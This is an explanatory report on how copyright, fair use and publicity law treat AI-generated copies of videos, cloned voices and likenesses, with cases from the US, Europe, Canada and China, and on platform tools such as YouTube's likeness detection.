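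Shared mistakes are even better evidence. If both videos give the same wrong date, though, the creator should check whether the error appears in an old newspaper that both writers could have used. A shared source would not explain why the other video repeats a name that speech-recognition software mistranscribed from her narration. The cloned voice would also support her account, because the uploader needed a recording of the narrator, but that recording could have come from another film.

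With Copy C, she may not be able to show copying at all. The subject, the facts and the muted colors all have other possible sources, and a high embedding score would only confirm that the films look alike. Her best chance is a fact that nobody had published before, such as something a witness told her on camera. If it appears in Copy C, the uploader probably watched her film or used a source that drew on it. That would be evidence that the uploader used her research, but anyone would still be free to repeat the fact.

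## How to judge whether a copy breaks copyright law

To prove infringement under US law, a creator must own a valid copyright and show that the uploader copied the video and took a substantial amount of what the copyright protects. The uploader can still win by showing that the use was fair. European and Canadian law treat remixes differently, so the same video may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

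### What the creator can claim

Copyright protects a video from the moment someone records it, provided a human author made it with at least a little creativity. The creator can claim only the parts she owns. If her documentary includes licensed archive clips, the archive normally holds the claim over those clips. If she generated its animated maps from a few short prompts, nobody may own them, in which case an uploader could reuse them freely.

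The next question is whether the defendant actually copied the work, because someone who independently makes a similar film doesn't infringe. But a defendant who did copy can't rely on the possibility of independent creation as a defense. In *Vedros v. Sterling Group*, a company that sells puppies had copied a photograph of a dog putting its front paws on a scale while a cat looked on, and used it above a blog post about canine obesity. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the judge rejected the argument that AI could have created something similar.

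### Facts, theories and research

In *Feist*, the telephone directory case, 1,309 of the listings in Feist's directory were identical to Rural's. The Supreme Court treated the names, towns and numbers as facts, which nobody creates. It said that choosing and arranging facts can be creative enough for copyright, but that Rural's alphabetical list of all its subscribers was not.

Copyright doesn't protect theories about history either. A. A. Hoehling wrote a book arguing that a crew member had sabotaged the airship *Hindenburg*, and Universal later released a film with the same explanation. In 1980 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Universal because Hoehling had presented his theory as an account of what really happened. If the first person to explain an event owned the explanation, nobody else could freely repeat, test or correct it.

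Copyright doesn't protect facts, and even a mistake can count as a fact. In *Corbello v. Valli* (2020), a dispute over the musical *Jersey Boys*, an appeals court held that writers who present a story as true can't later claim that parts of it are fiction. If a documentary gives a wrong date and a copy repeats it, the error may be excellent evidence of copying, but the creator probably has no copyright in it.

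Structure is harder to judge. Writing about copyright disputes between YouTubers in *A New Era in the Creator Economy*, Binker Cosen (2025) says that a title or thumbnail may be only an idea, and speech patterns and editing techniques only style, but that a sequence of information, graphics and shots "certainly constitutes expression". This is right for a scene-by-scene remake, which repeats hundreds of creative choices, but goes too far for a bare sequence of information, since two films about a bridge collapse will probably both start with the bridge's construction and end with the inquiry.

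### Substantial similarity

Federal courts in the western states usually compare works in two stages. A judge first compares specific elements such as plot, dialogue, pace and sequence of events, leaving out anything copyright doesn't protect. If enough similarity remains, a jury decides whether an ordinary viewer would find the two works substantially similar as a whole. Courts in New York describe the test differently but also discount unprotected material.

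Suppose the documentary and a suspected copy have 40 points in common. Of these, 25 are facts and 10 are things that almost any film on the subject would include, such as an opening shot of the river. Only the other five, perhaps the narrator's jokes and comparisons, are protected expression. The 40 matches may prove copying, but the creator's infringement claim depends mostly on those five and on whether she combined the rest in a distinctive way.

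No number of seconds or words is always safe to copy. Adding new material to the video doesn't help much either, because the court asks how much of the original the uploader took.

Copyright can also protect movement. *Hanagami v. Epic Games* (2023) concerned a dance animation in the video game *Fortnite*. The trial court dismissed the choreographer's claim after breaking his dance into individual poses, none of which he could own. An appeals court revived the case because choreography also includes timing, transitions and the use of space. A motion-transfer video can therefore infringe even if every pixel is new. Someone who copied the dance in "Storm" might have taken protected choreography, but anyone may use a wave or a simple dance step.

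### When copyright protects a character

Mark Towle built and sold replicas of the Batmobile, and DC Comics sued him. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit) ruled that copyright can protect a car as a character. Under the court's test, a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, stay recognizable through consistent traits wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. The Batmobile qualified because it had kept its bat-like look, advanced weapons and role as Batman's crime-fighting car through many redesigns.

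Many invented characters fail this test. The creator of the Moodsters, five color-coded characters who each stood for an emotion, sued Disney over *Inside Out*, and the same court ruled against her in 2020. Copyright doesn't protect the idea of giving emotions colors, and the Moodsters had changed too much between versions, from insect-like creatures to small bears.

An AI picture of Mario would very likely contain a protected character, whether the user typed his name or only "videogame, plumber". A documentary's creator can't make the same claim over its presenter, because she is a real person rather than an invented character.

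### Why style alone is free

In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and people used it to make their photographs look like stills from the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. A typical image combined the user's snapshot with soft colors, simplified faces and a painted background. Ghibli doesn't own any of these features individually, so most of these pictures probably didn't infringe its copyright under US law. Whether OpenAI needed permission to train on Ghibli's films is a separate question.

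The answer changes if the picture includes Totoro, the large furry spirit from Ghibli's *My Neighbor Totoro*, or copies the composition of a particular scene. A user who asks only for a style may still get a picture that does both.

Style can also contribute to infringement when someone copies it along with other details. Saul Steinberg drew a *New Yorker* cover showing Manhattan as the center of the world. Columbia Pictures' poster for *Moscow on the Hudson* showed different buildings from a similar viewpoint, in the same sketchy style and with similar lettering. In 1987 a New York court found that the poster infringed because the studio, though free to draw a New Yorker's view of the world, had copied too much of how Steinberg drew it.

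### The underwater dog

Courts have decided few cases about individuals who used AI to make copies. One of the clearest, from Düsseldorf, Germany, involved a photographer who specialized in pictures of dogs diving for toys. According to Fstoppers' *A German Court Says an AI Comic Made From a Dog Photo*, a former business partner who ran a dog school uploaded one of her photos to an AI tool, generated a comic-style version and published it on his website.

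An appeals court in Düsseldorf ruled for the dog school on April 2, 2026. heise online's *AI images in copyright law* explains that German courts had previously compared the overall impression of two pictures. The Düsseldorf court instead asked whether the new image had taken the specific elements that made the photograph creative, such as its framing, lighting and depth of field. A dog reaching for a toy underwater was only an idea, which copyright does not protect. The AI picture differed from the photograph in its perspective and in the dog's anatomy and movement.

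Digital Camera World's *German court rules against photographer* criticized the decision and called the two pictures "incredibly similar". They share a subject that the photographer had made her specialty, and the tool started from her file, but the method of copying doesn't determine what ends up in the output. If the dog school had used a setting that added less noise, the tool might have kept her framing and lighting, and she would have had a much better case. The ruling came in proceedings for a preliminary injunction, not after a full trial.

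### Who owns an AI-made remix

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the output to make the user its author. People can still own what they contribute, such as narration they wrote, edits they made by hand, or a creative arrangement of AI-generated clips. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* describes the Office's decision to leave a comic book's story and layout under copyright but not its AI-generated pictures. The Supreme Court has declined to hear a challenge to the rule that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted.

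US law also gives no copyright in any part of a remix or other new work that uses someone else's material unlawfully. An uploader who infringes the documentary by replacing its presenter can't claim copyright in the altered footage, however long he spent on it.

Ownership and infringement are separate questions, but each can affect the other. In Düsseldorf, the dog school tried to rely on a German rule that permits free adaptations of existing works. The appeals court held that an adaptation qualifies only if it is itself a protected work. As heise online reports, anyone claiming authorship of an AI image must prove it, and the defendant hadn't explained his prompts or creative decisions. He won anyway because he had taken only an idea. D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement* advises users to document their prompts, settings and selection process.

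### Fair use: the purpose of a copy

Fair use matters once the uploader has taken enough protected expression to infringe. The uploader then has to justify the use, and US courts weigh four factors together rather than tallying them: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market.

*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) is the leading case on parody. The rap group 2 Live Crew borrowed the opening line and bass riff of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a crude comic version. The Supreme Court asked whether the new song was transformative, meaning that it added something new with a further purpose or different character. The Court ruled that a parody can be fair use even if its makers sell it. A parodist has to borrow from the song she is mocking, but someone who uses the song to mock something else needs another reason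 for borrowing from it.

*Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) made it harder to defend a copy by pointing to its new look or meaning. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that Andy Warhol could base one illustration on her portrait of Prince. Warhol made 15 more works from it. After Prince died in 2016, the publisher Condé Nast paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to use one of them on a magazine cover, and Goldsmith got nothing.

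The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the first factor favored Goldsmith. Both pictures illustrated magazine stories about Prince, and the foundation hadn't shown why it needed her photograph in particular. The Court considered only this use and this factor. According to the law firm Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), courts were still dealing with the ruling through 2025.

After *Warhol*, an uploader can't make a copy fair just by running it through a style filter. The "Storm" imitations are harder to judge. The version with Elon Musk may mock Musk rather than the music video, which would give its maker less reason to copy Gavras's work. The dancing dogs are funny because they deflate a tense, menacing scene, so their maker could plausibly argue that they parody it. But a court might see only a cute animal video that doesn't comment on the original and could have used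 any dance.

### Reaction videos, amount and market harm

In *Hosseinzadeh v. Klein* (2017), a judge applied fair use to an ordinary YouTube dispute. Matt Hosseinzadeh had made a comic video of about five and a half minutes in which his character pursues a woman. Ethan and Hila Klein responded with a video of almost 14 minutes that showed 3 minutes and 15 seconds of his, or about 60%, but they kept pausing it to mock and discuss it. The judge ruled for the Kleins without a trial.

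This doesn't make every reaction video fair. Binker Cosen quotes the judge's observation that some are "more akin to a group viewing session without commentary". She also describes how the streamer Félix Lengyel, known as xQc, left the room for ten minutes during a livestream while someone else's video kept playing, which would be hard to call criticism.

The nature of the original rarely decides a case. Courts allow more copying from factual works than from fiction, and more from published works than from unpublished ones. This helps someone who quotes a published documentary, but is little help to someone who copies all of it.

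The amount copied has to fit the purpose. The Kleins could use 60% of a short video because they were commenting on it scene by scene. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted only about 300 words, or 0.15%, of Gerald Ford's unpublished 200,000-word memoir, but had chosen the passages people most wanted to read, including Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon.

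Market harm depends mainly on whether people would watch the copy instead of the original. A harsh review may persuade viewers to avoid a film, but under *Campbell* that loss doesn't count against fair use. Viewers would hardly have treated the Kleins' video as a substitute for Hosseinzadeh's.

The same reaction can have different effects on different platforms. Orr Piamenta, who makes video essays as Pinely, lets the streamer Hasan Piker react to his work on Twitch, where viewers come mainly to see Piker. Piamenta objects when other people put those reactions on YouTube, where viewers choose videos by subject and the reaction competes with his original. Binker Cosen reports that one such reupload got more views than his original on its first day.

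### The case for remixing

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues in *Remix* (2008) that many people cut up films and songs the way writers quote text. Nobody needs permission to quote a sentence in an essay, so he wants copyright law to exempt amateur remixing. In 2013 a record label had one of his own lectures taken off YouTube because it included clips of people dancing to a song the label controlled. The Electronic Frontier Foundation represented him, and the label settled.

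The Foundation treats fair use as a protection for free speech, because copyright owners could otherwise use their rights to silence critics. For example, the target of a parody could block it by refusing permission. Disputed claims can also discourage people who have done nothing wrong. Binker Cosen cites 2019 research by Penney suggesting that 72% of people who receive infringement notices would be less inclined to share material in future.

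The Organization for Transformative Works, which runs the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, holds that noncommercial fan stories, art and videos are legitimate creative work. Fans use familiar characters to tell stories the original makers left out, and many learn to write or edit in the process. In 2010 remix makers won a US exemption that let them break DVD encryption to take short clips for noncommercial videos.

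AI strengthens part of this case, because people who can't draw or edit can now take part. Remixing can also help the people who are copied. Some large channels let others repost their clips, which the YouTubers Colin Rosenblum and Samir Chaudry call "free advertising". The social-experiment channel Cut invited Cody Ko, who regularly made reactions to its videos, to appear in them.

Rights holders answer that many remixes take an audience or a fee that belongs to someone else. US law gives copyright owners control over adaptations such as sequels, translations and film versions. Adaptations all add something new, so if novelty were enough for fair use, that right would mean little. Goldsmith was already licensing her photograph for artists to use, and she wanted to be paid rather than to stop them.

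Smaller creators can also rely less on the promised exposure. The YouTuber Jack Douglass notes that people rarely watch the same video twice, so a viewer who has seen a reupload has little reason to look for the original. Lost views also weaken a creator's position in negotiations with sponsors, who are the main source of income for most creators, according to Binker Cosen.

However, the licensing argument can become circular. Almost any use could earn a fee if the law required one, so an unpaid fee can't by itself prove that a use was unfair. Courts therefore look for a licensing market that already exists or is likely to develop. There is such a market for magazine illustrations and dubbed videos, but hardly any for mockery of one's own work.

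The advocates are most convincing about remixes that depend on viewers recognizing the source, which include most of the parody and fan work they defend. Their argument gives little support to someone who disguises a documentary so that viewers will think it is new. AI creates more cases between these two, because an uploader can now restyle a whole film in the evening Lessig's amateur spent cutting clips together, and earn advertising money from it.

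### Parody and pastiche in Europe

European Union law has a list of specific exceptions rather than a general fair use rule. One of them covers caricature, parody and pastiche. Few people paid attention to the word "pastiche" until a German dispute about two seconds of music.

In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham looped a rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" under Sabrina Setlur's song "Nur mir". Kraftwerk sued in 1999, and in 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that sampling a recording without permission can infringe the record producer's rights, even if the sample is very short. But a sample doesn't infringe those rights if the artist has changed it so much that listeners can't recognize it (CJEU press release, 2026). Pelham's sample was recognizable, so he needed a legal exception to use it without permission.

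The court defined pastiche on April 14, 2026, and IPPT's *CJEU* (2026) summarizes the test. A pastiche must evoke an existing work, differ from it noticeably, and use some of its characteristic elements in a recognizable artistic or creative dialogue with it. The dialogue may be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. It need only be recognizable to someone who knows the original, and the artist's actual intention doesn't matter.

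Klassen-Rock (2026) reports in *Metall auf Metall* that Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the test on September 3 and ruled that Pelham's sample was a lawful pastiche. A lower court had found that "Nur mir" was neither humorous nor an imitation of the sample's style, so the exception evidently covers more than jokes and homages. The ruling applies only from June 7, 2021, when Germany's pastiche exception took effect, so it doesn't excuse everything Pelham did before then.

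The EU court said the exception doesn't cover every creative use, and IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) notes that it excludes concealed imitations and plagiarism. That would count against an uploader who replaces a presenter to hide where the footage came from. The dancing-dog "Storm" would have a better chance in Europe than in the United States, because its maker wouldn't have to show that it criticizes the original. It openly evokes the music video, looks noticeably different and is recognizably a joke about it. According to the fan site PhantaNews' *The EU Court Clarifies the »Pastiche« Concept*, the judgment has significantly improved the position of fan art, though courts haven't yet ruled on the question.

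The judgment left unclear how to treat style. Before the ruling, the court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, warned that closely imitating a single work's style can mean copying protected elements, especially in combination. The court noted only that the exception applies to protected elements. An uploader who borrows only an unprotected style doesn't need the exception.

### Canada's exception for user-generated content

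Canada has had a copyright exception for user-generated content since 2012. An individual may use published material in a new work and post that work online for solely noncommercial purposes. The person must also credit the source where reasonable, have good reason to believe that the source copy was lawful, and avoid substantially harming the original's market. The new work can't substitute for the original.

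A fan who posts a credited remix without earning money from it can meet these conditions, but most channels that copy documentaries for advertising revenue cannot. The exception also requires the new work to have copyright of its own. Canadian law ties copyright to an author's skill and judgment, so a video that AI generates from a short prompt may not qualify, even if the person who posted it meets every other condition.

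### Face swaps and character models in China

A Shanghai case is the closest published match to Copy A. A photographer, Chen, had filmed 13 short videos of people in historical costumes, and a company's app let users replace the faces in them. China Justice Observer's *SPC’s 2024 Typical IP Cases Include AI Face-Swap Ruling* (2025) reports that the court found the altered videos substantially similar to Chen's in their scenes, movements and other elements, despite the new faces. The court rejected the company's fair use argument, noting its income from advertising and memberships. Chen received 7,500 yuan in total, about $80 per video.

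The defendant was the company that ran the app, but the reasoning about similarity would apply equally to an individual uploader. China's Supreme People's Court included the case among its typical intellectual property cases of 2024, which gives it more influence than a small local award would normally have.

Another Shanghai court ruled against an individual in November 2025. A user named Li had trained a LoRA add-on for an image model on more than 20 images of Medusa, a character in the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and published it so that other people could generate pictures of her. According to news reports collected in the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), Li had to pay 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), including 20,000 yuan for the rights holder's legal and investigation costs.

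According to HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, Li infringed the rights to reproduce the character and distribute it online, but not the right to adapt it. The Shanghai court reasoned that he hadn't contributed enough creativity for his model or its pictures to count as new works. This lack of authorship defeated the adaptation claim against Li, although it deprived the defendant in the Düsseldorf case of a defense. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reports that an appeal court upheld the user's liability in what appears to be the same dispute.

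The German and Chinese decisions do not bind US judges. They suggest that courts can assess AI copies with existing methods, by comparing the expression in the two works and largely ignoring the software that produced the copy.

### Judging Copies A, B and C

The table applies US law to each copy, assuming the creator owns the documentary's footage and script.

| Element | Copy A (replaced presenter) | Copy B (paraphrased script) | Copy C (same facts and style) |
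|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | Taken and protected | Not taken | Not taken |
| Narration | Taken and protected if the soundtrack remains | Could go either way | Not taken |
| Facts and theories | Free to take | Free to take | Free to take |
| Choice and order of material | Taken and probably protected | Could go either way | Probably free unless very close |
| Visual style | Adds little to the claim | Not taken | Free by itself |
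| Fair use | Very unlikely | Unlikely if the script infringes | Probably not needed |
| Likely result | Infringes | Uncertain | Lawful |

Copy A almost certainly infringes. Its uploader copied the documentary's shots, editing and camera work, and using a new presenter doesn't excuse the copying. A fair use defense would probably fail because Copy A informs the same audience about the same subject, uses nearly the whole film and gives viewers little reason to watch the original. The result could be different if the uploader had used only a few short scenes and the new presenter had criticized the documentary's claims.

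Whether Copy B infringes depends on how closely the uploader followed the script. If the narrator says that a bridge collapsed at dawn and killed nine workers, anyone can report those facts in other words. But if she says, "The bridge had been dying for years, and the town had learned to sleep through its groans," a copy that says, "For years the town slept while its dying bridge groaned," has taken her metaphor as well as the facts. One such sentence probably wouldn't be enough to infringe, but thirty of them in the same order, with the same jokes, might well be.

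Word-matching scores are a poor guide to infringement. A sentence-by-sentence translation can infringe, because the right to translate belongs to the copyright owner, while a factual summary may share many words with the original and be lawful. The creator's best evidence would be a list of the script's invented comparisons, jokes and transitions beside their counterparts in the copy, with the facts removed. If a court found that Copy B had taken enough of them, fair use would be a weak defense, since the copy serves the same purpose as the documentary and competes for the same viewers. Imitating the narrator's voice wouldn't affect the copyright claim over the script.

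Copy C is probably lawful. Its maker may use the same facts, muted colors, paper cut-outs and slow zooms over maps, even after watching the documentary many times. The creator's case would be stronger if Copy C reproduced one of her visual inventions, such as a paper bridge made from the victims' letters that tears at the same point in the story. A court could see that as a scene she had created, not just a style, and might find infringement even though every frame was new.

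## What to do when a face or voice is copied

The narrator whose voice Copy B imitates has no copyright claim over the imitation. He may have a claim under state law, and YouTube may remove the video if he complains. Both options work better for people the public can recognize.

### Why copyright doesn't cover a face or voice

Copyright covers only works of authorship, and neither a face nor the sound of a voice is one. The copyright in a photograph of a face normally belongs to the photographer. The copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, so even a close imitation of a voice doesn't infringe it. A voice clone reading new words usually counts as an imitation.

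In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency, which had a license for the song, hired one of her former backup singers and told her to sound like Midler's record. In 1988 a federal appeals court acknowledged that copyright doesn't protect a voice, but held that advertisers who deliberately imitate a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product violate her rights under California law. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

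### What a publicity claim requires

Midler relied on what lawyers now call the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. The details vary by state. Under the version that California judges developed, a claimant has to prove four things:

1. The defendant used the claimant's identity.
2. The defendant gained from the use, commercially or otherwise.
3. The claimant didn't consent.
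4. The use harmed the claimant.

A narrator whose voice has been copied should check his contract before claiming that he didn't consent, because it may allow synthetic versions of his voice. Since 2025, California and New York have refused to enforce some vague clauses that let a producer replace a performer with a digital replica.

The First Amendment also limits publicity claims. News reports, biographies and parodies can generally use real people's identities without permission. Copy B is a documentary, so its uploader would argue that it is protected speech too. The narrator could reply that the video isn't about him and that the uploader simply wanted free narration. He could cite *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), in which the Supreme Court ruled for a human cannonball after a television station broadcast his entire 15-second act. But that station showed a real performance, whereas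 the narrator never spoke the words in Copy B.

Federal copyright law can also override a publicity claim that is really about reusing a recording. The singer Debra Laws lost on this ground in 2006, after her record company licensed a sample of her singing for someone else's song. The narrator may therefore have a stronger publicity claim if the uploader cloned his voice than if the uploader copied his real voice from the soundtrack.

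### Why a little-known narrator has a harder case

Midler's voice was famous, and the agency had tried to hire her. Few people could name the narrator of a 12-minute documentary from his voice alone, so he may struggle to prove that the uploader used his identity. Even when a voice is well known, it can be hard to prove that it was copied. David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in January 2026, alleging that the male voice in its NotebookLM podcast tool imitates his. Google says the voice is based on a paid actor.

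The narrator would also have less to recover. A celebrity can claim the large fee an advertiser should have paid, while the narrator may have lost only a few hundred dollars. California's publicity statute sets minimum damages of $750, but it also makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. The court in Midler's case read the word "voice" in that statute to mean a person's actual voice, not an imitation, and a clone made from a real recording is not clearly either one.

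In some states, people don't have to be famous to sue over a copied voice. New York's privacy statute covers any living person whose voice someone uses for advertising or trade without written consent. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, an AI voice company, for selling clones of their voices under invented names. They had recorded their voices for anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their copyright claims but let their claims under the state's privacy and consumer-protection laws go ahead.

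That decision is the most encouraging for the narrator, but Lovo sold the voices themselves, which is more clearly "trade" than using one voice in a documentary.

### False endorsement and biometric privacy

Federal trademark law forbids using a person's identity in ways likely to mislead people about whether that person endorses or is connected with something. Tom Waits won more than $2 million from Frito-Lay and its advertising agency over a Doritos radio commercial that imitated his singing.

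Copy B doesn't name the narrator, and most viewers wouldn't think he endorsed it. The judge in the Lovo case also dismissed the two actors' trademark claims. Dylan Page, whom the News Baby account copied, would have better evidence, because even the account's maker believed some viewers thought Page ran it.

A claim under Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) doesn't require the claimant to be famous or to show that anyone was confused. The law requires a company to tell people in writing, and get their written consent, before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of their facial geometry. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A claimant needs a sufficient connection to Illinois and, in a voice case, must show that the company collected a voiceprint. A cloning tool reduces a voice to a list of numbers, but its maker can argue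 that these aren't a voiceprint because they are used to generate speech, not to identify anyone.

### The Isbell suit against Suno

The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno, which makes an AI song generator, in Boston federal court on August 31, 2026. Their lawsuit combines publicity and biometric claims. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno* points out that it contains no copyright claim. Many musicians have sold the rights to their recordings, but the plaintiffs argue that performers keep the rights to their identities unless they license those rights separately.

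The musicians' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes songs that Suno generated from prompts containing only a musician's name. The prompt "buddy guy" returned a blues song whose singer, the plaintiffs say, has Buddy Guy's timbre and phrasing. The name of the saxophonist Ed Calle, one of the plaintiffs, returned two Latin jazz songs with pictures of a saxophone and palm trees. The plaintiffs argue that Suno built a product in which a musician's name retrieves that musician's identity, not that any of these songs copies a recording. They also allege that Suno stored measurements of singers' pitch and breathing, which they consider voiceprints.

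These examples aren't equally strong. If listeners agree that the blues singer sounds like Buddy Guy, that example resembles Midler's case. The Calle songs mainly show that the model connects his name with his instrument and genre, and the plaintiffs say they don't claim to own any genre or style.

Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case on November 3. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reports that Suno's lawyers compared a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". They argued that the First Amendment protects naming an artist to describe a sound, and that states can't protect styles that Congress chose to leave unprotected. Suno also says its software converts names into general tags, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock." The plaintiffs reply that users can get past the filter by putting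 spaces between the letters of a name.

On November 24 the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that added 16 plaintiffs, for a total of 20. The additions include The Chicks and the estates of Willie Colón and Sam Moore (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). The suit relies on BIPA and the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. Suno had objected that the original four plaintiffs couldn't sue under the laws of states where they didn't live, and the new plaintiffs come from ten more states.

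The amended complaint also covers v6, a model released in September that Suno says it trained from scratch on licensed music. The plaintiffs argue that a record label's license doesn't include the performer's identity. They say v6 produced trombone salsa when prompted with Colón's name and put the name in the lyrics. In *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno*, Costa (2026) observes that the case now concerns the product Suno currently sells as well as how it trained earlier models.

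Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day, but only because the amended complaint had replaced the one Suno was challenging. She hasn't ruled on whether the claims are valid, and Suno can file a new motion.

The narrator's case differs from the musicians' because typing his name into a voice tool would probably not produce a voice like his. The uploader had to supply a sample of it. If Illinois law applied, a ruling that stored vocal measurements are voiceprints could still help him against the company that cloned his voice.

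### New laws on digital replicas

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, protects everyone's voice, not just celebrities'. It covers both actual and simulated voices, so a clone clearly counts, but people must be able to readily identify whose voice it is. A little-known narrator still has to show that they can. The Act also applies to anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to make unauthorized replicas of particular people.

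Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers who know that an ad contains a synthetic performer to disclose it conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law defines a synthetic performer as one that viewers wouldn't recognize as any real performer, so it applies to invented people. An ad featuring "Mila Vasari", the fictional guitarist in the reskinned videos, might need a disclosure, but the law wouldn't help Sophie Lloyd, whose performances those videos copied.

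Denmark's government proposed a much broader right in 2025. It would amend the country's copyright law to protect anyone's appearance and voice against realistic digital imitation, with exceptions for parody and satire. The protection would last for 50 years after the person's death. It wouldn't depend on fame or commercial use, the two points on which ordinary people's publicity claims in the US most often fail.

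### The NO FAKES Act

The United States has no general federal law on digital replicas. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30 (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). A single senator's objection is decisive only when a sponsor asks to pass a bill without a formal vote, so the Senate could still take it up in the ordinary way. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on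 January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Under the NO FAKES Act, platforms would have to remove replicas that the person portrayed hadn't licensed. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that they would also have to monitor for replicas and could be liable for up to $750,000 per work. Classifying the right to control one's face and voice as intellectual property matters because Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most claims over users' posts, makes an exception for intellectual property. Courts disagree about whether that exception includes state publicity rights.

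Critics object on free-speech grounds mainly because they expect platforms to remove too much. A platform could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars for keeping an unlawful replica, but would lose almost nothing by deleting a lawful parody. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the 2025 version of the bill would push platforms toward automatic filters, threaten general-purpose tools and make it too easy to unmask anonymous critics. Filters are a particular worry because the same clip can be unlawful in an advertisement and lawful in a news report about that advertisement.

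Supporters of the NO FAKES Act reply that it has exceptions for news, documentaries, criticism, satire and parody, and penalties for knowingly false notices. They also argue that state laws leave most people without a practical remedy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, includes "students and everyday Americans" among those who need protection, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026).

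The supporters are right that the bill doesn't ban parody. But the exception may not help much, because a judge would apply it only after months of argument, while a platform has to decide quickly and faces a penalty only for leaving an unlawful video up. The bill would be easier to defend if it made restoring a lawful video as simple as removing an unlawful one.

### How YouTube's likeness detection works

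YouTube has a system that looks for AI-altered faces, much as Content ID looks for copyrighted footage. According to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), YouTube began developing it in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency and tested it with well-known creators.

YouTube then opened likeness detection to the roughly 4 million eligible creators in its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with them, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18*. In 2026, YouTube extended the tool to politicians, journalists and celebrities. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) says celebrities don't need a channel to use it. The tool is now available to all creators aged 18 or over, except in some countries.

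YouTube's help page describes the process:

1. The creator consents to biometric matching, then provides a government ID and a short video of their face. Verification can take up to five days.
2. The software searches each newly uploaded video once for the faces of enrolled people. It may therefore miss a copy that someone posted before the creator enrolled.
3. The creator reviews possible matches in YouTube Studio. Some may be genuine clips of the creator, which call for a copyright complaint instead.
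4. The creator can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright request or archive the match, which leaves the video online.
5. YouTube decides whether to remove the video. It considers, among other things, whether the video is parody or satire.

A likeness claim can also block a video. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that uploaders can dispute the claim on four grounds and that a blocked video doesn't add a strike to their channel. The person whose face or voice was copied can't choose to leave the video up and collect its advertising revenue, as a rights holder often can with Content ID.

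YouTube told Axios that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal in the tool's first year. The low number may mean most matches are harmless, but it doesn't show how many fakes the software misses.

The system still covers voices only partially. In September 2026 YouTube added voice matching, but *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes it as an extra layer to make likeness matches more accurate. On December 4 YouTube announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) that it now detects AI imitations of singing voices. A narrator who neither sings nor appears on screen may still have to find copies of his voice himself.

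He can then use YouTube's ordinary privacy complaint form, which doesn't require enrollment. Tech.co's *YouTube Now Lets You Report AI-Generated Videos That Look Like You* quotes the rule as covering synthetic content that "looks or sounds like you" if the imitation is realistic.

### TikTok and Meta

TikTok's rules ban AI-generated likenesses of private adults who haven't given permission. For public figures, they ban only certain uses, such as fake endorsements or harassment. Being unknown therefore helps in a complaint to TikTok, although it weakens a publicity claim. The person copied normally has to find the video and report it.

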